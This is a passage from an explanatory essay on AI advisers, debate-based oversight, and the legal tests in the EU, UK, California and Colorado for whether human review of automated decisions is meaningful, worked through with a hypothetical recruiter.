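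Another weakness may be that a judge accepts a false claim simply because she already believes it, as Irving and colleagues feared. The COVID-19 experiment is mildly reassuring, because people sceptical of mainstream views improved by 7 points after debates, as much as everyone else. But the advantage of debate over a single adviser was only about 5 points for the sceptics, which could be chance, compared with 15 for the others.

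A judge can protect herself somewhat by acting only when she is sure. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the most confident 28 per cent of answers after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all answers. She could send the questions she is less sure about to someone else.

### Who picks the advisers

A company that sells both advisers could supply a critic too weak to find anything, just as competing proxy advisers would be useless if one firm ran them all. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing, before use, whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge then checks the critic's claims. An organisation could run this test on old cases with known outcomes and use the results to choose its critic.

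If people choose their own advisers, they might pick ones who agree with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 121 people and eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. A questionnaire had established what each person valued. Suppose it showed that someone put family first. One adviser told her to keep the family time because being there matters, and another gave the same advice because it would leave her free for a bigger job later. A third told her to take the promotion because the money would help her care for her children.

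People chose the third kind of adviser, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, most often, in 40 per cent of choices. They seem willing to hear a conflicting recommendation if it appeals to what they care about. That is encouraging for anyone who wants judges to seek out disagreement, although this kind of adviser may also be the most persuasive. The study didn't offer an adviser that differed on both values and decision, so it can't show whether people would choose one. It also didn't measure whether anyone took the advice.

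When participants considered new tasks, more of them preferred the adviser that agreed with them on both counts. The share who wanted none of the three also rose, from 12 per cent for a consultation to 38 per cent for letting an AI act on their behalf. Many people evidently want to make the decision themselves even when an adviser shares their values.

A second opinion may do little for a client if her first adviser can predict it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, modelled a professional whose client sometimes asks her own AI as well. Suppose an estate agent wants his client to price her house at £300,000. He can ask the same AI himself, so he knows that it will value the house at £260,000, and he knows that she will average the two figures. If she always consults it, he tells her £340,000 and she arrives at £300,000, so he keeps all the real authority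 even though she has heard two advisers.

If she consults the AI only half the time and he can't tell when, his best figure is £308,000. She will then settle on £308,000 without the AI or £284,000 with it, so he never gets exactly his target. That helps her only if his target was wrong. If the house really is worth £300,000, asking the AI costs her £16,000.

The model assumes she takes both figures at face value. She could instead ask each adviser for recent sales of similar houses nearby, and an agent who had added £40,000 to cancel out her AI would struggle to find sales that supported his price.

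## How the law tests whether human involvement is real

A borrower can't choose what advice her bank takes, so lawmakers in several places have given her rights when a machine makes the decision. Many of these rights apply only if no person was really involved. If any human signature counted as involvement, a company could avoid the rules by paying someone to click "approve" on every decision.

### When a credit score is the decision

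Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them. The leading case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the weight of each factor and said its clients made the actual decisions.

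This left her with nobody to question, because SCHUFA, which had the formula, said it had decided nothing, and the lender that made the decision didn't have the formula. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) resolved this by treating the score itself as the decision. Under the judgment, Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. No person took part in calculating the score. The German court that referred the case had also found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, so the score played a "determining role".

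The judges therefore looked at how lenders generally respond to a low score, and didn't have to examine what anyone at the bank had done with the file. A post on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on this factual finding. So the same score can be a decision when it goes to one bank and only information when it goes to another. If one bank refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores and another refuses 60, SCHUFA has probably made a decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's. The court set no cutoff, and SCHUFA doesn't control what either bank does.

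A bank that had never seen the scores might turn down most of the same people. The CJEU didn't have to deal with this problem, because the German court had asked about lenders who draw "strongly" on the score.

A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person scored explicitly consents. That person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained this requirement in a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose credit assessment had led to a woman being refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The company could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which she could check and dispute, but giving her a complicated formula would not be enough.

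### Whether the reviewer did anything

In SCHUFA, one company produced the score and another issued the refusal, but when a single company runs the software and employs the reviewer, courts have to look at the review itself. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did so in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and argued that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. The court wasn't persuaded that the review was much more than symbolic, because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. Ola's software docked drivers' earnings for rides it classed as invalid, with no human involved, and the court treated those deductions as automated decisions too.

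Uber lost on this point because it couldn't show that its reviewers were meaningfully involved in the decisions. They may have studied every case for an hour, but only Uber could have proved that.

The UK now has its own version of the rule in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, or automated predictions about a person. Ministers can also make regulations that classify particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not.

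A British company generally faces less serious consequences for failing this test than an EU one. UK law now generally allows fully automated decisions if the company tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law places tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British company therefore has less reason to hire a nominal reviewer, though it may still want one to avoid having to provide these safeguards.

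British public bodies have an older duty to inform themselves before they decide, whether or not a computer is involved. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock's test was whether a minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

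Tameside comes close to banning rubber-stamping, but the ban is weak because later courts have let the decision-maker choose how much to inquire, and they step in only if that choice was irrational. The Court of Appeal made the duty somewhat more demanding in 2005, in a case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. It held that a minister isn't assumed to know what his officials know. They don't have to tell him everything, but they must tell him enough that he considers whatever the law requires him to consider. If judges applied the same reasoning to software, an official couldn't defend a decision by pointing out that the model had used 20,000 variables.

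### Two American states draw the line in different places

New rules on automated decisions take effect in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027. California's apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), they do not apply to a company if its reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

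Colorado's law covers far more. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* can apply to software even if a person makes every decision, as long as the software "materially influences" decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing or insurance. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the options.

The law firm Seyfarth called the meaning of "materially influences" the most important unresolved issue in Colorado's draft rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), an August draft, listed four things to consider, including whether the decision-maker had seen the primary evidence and whether the decision matched the AI's output.

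The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, and they put the burden of proof on the employer. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes them at length. If software scores or ranks an applicant and the employer looks at the result before or during the decision, the state presumes that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided:

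- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had the expertise to judge the subject

Evidence that the employer has departed from the software's output also helps.

One example in the rules is a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. The presumption still applies to her, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

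An employer that fails to rebut the presumption can keep using the software, but it must tell applicants about the software, explain its role within 30 days of rejecting someone, and offer a human review on request where that is "commercially reasonable". The presumption doesn't establish that anyone discriminated.

The second reviewer must have training, consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output", and the adopted rules forbid AI from helping. But the statute entitles her to know the main factors behind the output, so she may well learn the software's recommendation before she decides. Recording her own view first might not protect her from its influence, as the doctors who gave up correct answers showed. Explaining the output may not help either. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* notes that explanations and confidence scores haven't reliably improved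 how well people and AI perform together.

### The EU's duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and run AI systems, whereas the GDPR and the two American laws classify decisions. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI, which includes software that ranks job applicants, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly mentions. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

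In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has specified how companies should carry out human oversight or who the overseer should be, and that the person who overrides the system bears the consequences. The first complaint goes a little too far, because Article 14 is fairly specific about what the overseer must be able to do. But it sets no minimum time per case, and the power to reverse an output is of little use to someone whose bonus depends on not using it.

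### One recruiter under every test

Suppose a private company gets 300 applications for a job. Software gives each applicant a match score from 0 to 100 and ranks them. A recruiter sees the scores, spends 40 seconds on each file and picks 15 people to interview. She is free to reject the ranking. She turns down Maria, who scored 38.

| Test | Facts that matter most | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
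| SCHUFA | Whether an outside firm supplies the score, and how often a low one leads to rejection | The score is itself a decision if nearly everyone with a low one is out |
| Uber and Ola | What the recruiter did in the 40 seconds, and her qualifications | An automated decision unless the employer can show a real assessment |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | How far the rejection rests on the score | Uncertain, but the safeguards apply if her part wasn't meaningful |
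| Tameside | Whether a public body is exercising public powers | Doesn't apply |
| California | Whether she understood the score and analysed anything else | Outside the rules if she did both |
| Colorado | Whether she saw the score before deciding, and what the employer can prove | Within the law unless the employer has good evidence of her review |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the software's design lets her oversee it effectively | A duty on the software's maker, with no verdict on Maria's rejection |

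The recruiter's formal authority to reject the ranking helps the employer under most of these tests but isn't enough under any of them. California's test is the easiest for the employer to meet. If the recruiter understands the score and actually weighs Maria's CV against it, the company may fall outside California's rules but still be covered by Colorado's.

Forty seconds isn't decisive either, because the time a recruiter needs depends on the application. A recruiter can see in five seconds that Maria lacks the nursing licence a job requires, but can't assess her portfolio of 30 drawings for a design job in 40 seconds. Colorado's standard of "time reasonably necessary" allows for this difference, but a fixed minimum would not.

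SCHUFA is harder to apply if the company built the software itself. The CJEU was worried that, when three parties are involved, the one that calculates the score couldn't be held to account. Maria's employer would both hold the formula and make the decision, so a court would probably focus on whether the recruiter's review was real, as in Amsterdam.

Tameside would matter if the recruiter were a council officer using similar software to decide who gets social housing. If she turned a family down after 40 seconds, they could argue that she never took reasonable steps to learn about their circumstances. The council would reply that the form contained everything she needed, and judges would give the council a lot of leeway.

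### Would Maria have got an interview without the score?

Time, competence, evidence and the power to refuse make it possible for a person to catch a mistake. Economists ask instead whether different advice would have changed the outcome. The employer could test this by hiding the scores from the recruiter for a random half of applicants.

Suppose it does this for a year. Of every 100 applicants with low scores, the recruiter rejects 99 when she can see the scores and 90 when she can't. The scores therefore change the outcome for at least nine of every 100.

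But the experiment can't show whether Maria was one of the nine. If the scores never helped anyone in this group, one in 11 of the rejected applicants lost an interview because of them. If Maria had to prove that she had probably lost the interview because of her score, she would fail. So would the other 98 rejected applicants, even though nine of the 99 would be right to blame the score.

This is a good argument for Colorado's presumption. It gives all 99 an explanation and the chance to ask for a second look, which is more than the 90 whose result didn't depend on the score should get. But this remedy costs little compared with damages, so including them does little harm. The presumption would be much harder to defend if the law made employers compensate everyone it covered.

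The legal conditions and the economists' measure can also give opposite results. One recruiter might spend ten minutes on every file and often change her mind because the score draws her attention to something she missed. Another might glance at each file and reject the people he has always rejected, whatever the score. The software influences the first recruiter more, yet she meets the legal conditions far better. The law is right to rank her higher, since she is much more likely to notice when the score is wrong. But Colorado's law more clearly covers the software her employer uses than the software his employer uses, because its two-part definition requires the output to affect the outcome. His employer would still have to rebut the presumption, and his poor review would make that difficult.

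To measure whether the recruiter's involvement is real in the legal sense, the employer would have to give her some wrong scores and see whether she rejected them, like the planted errors suggested for hospitals. It could use invented applicants so that no real person lost an interview.

### Meeting the tests on paper

A company can satisfy many of these conditions without changing a single decision. It can state in the job description that recruiters may reject the ranking, give them an hour of training and add a box to tick for "I have reviewed the file independently". Cigna's doctors had the expertise and the authority to refuse, and still signed denials at 1.2 seconds each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* asks for "objective indicators" of meaningful human involvement. It suggests that these might include authority to review relevant information and to approve,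 modify or reject a recommendation, but a reviewer could have all of that authority and never open a file.

Colorado's use of past disagreement as evidence can also be gamed. An employer could tell its recruiters to interview two randomly chosen low-scoring applicants a month. It would then have a record of disagreeing with the software, although nobody had exercised any judgement.

These are serious weaknesses, but paper requirements still have some value. The recruiter's 300 files took her three hours and 20 minutes. If the employer claims that each got a five-minute review, the software's records should show about 25 hours of work, and a regulator can compare the two. An employer that actually pays for the 25 hours has much less to gain by preventing her from using them. And because the employer has to produce the evidence, keeping no records is no longer its safest course. It would be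 if Maria had to prove what happened inside the company.

The second reviews could also expose a bad first review. If reviewers working without AI reverse 30 of 100 rejections, the recruiters' original checks were probably poor. This depends on people asking for a review, and few patients appeal insurance denials, which suggests that most people won't ask. A regulator would learn more from a random sample of rejections than from the ones people contest.

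For now, Colorado employers may face little pressure to do more than complete the paperwork. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, companies have 60 days to fix a violation, and a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the attorney general's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". He objects on behalf of the Chamber of Commerce that the promise isn't binding, and wants at least twelve months before the duties apply. He has a point about the uncertainty, but a company whose recruiters read 300 files in an afternoon already knows roughly what they can check.

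An employer that wanted better evidence than a ticked box could randomly hide the scores from its recruiter and present the results. The statute covers only output that affects the outcome, so proof that the recruiter chose the same kinds of people with and without the scores ought to count in the employer's favour. The list of evidence that Staney quotes doesn't mention experiments, so the first employer to try this couldn't be sure the results would be accepted.
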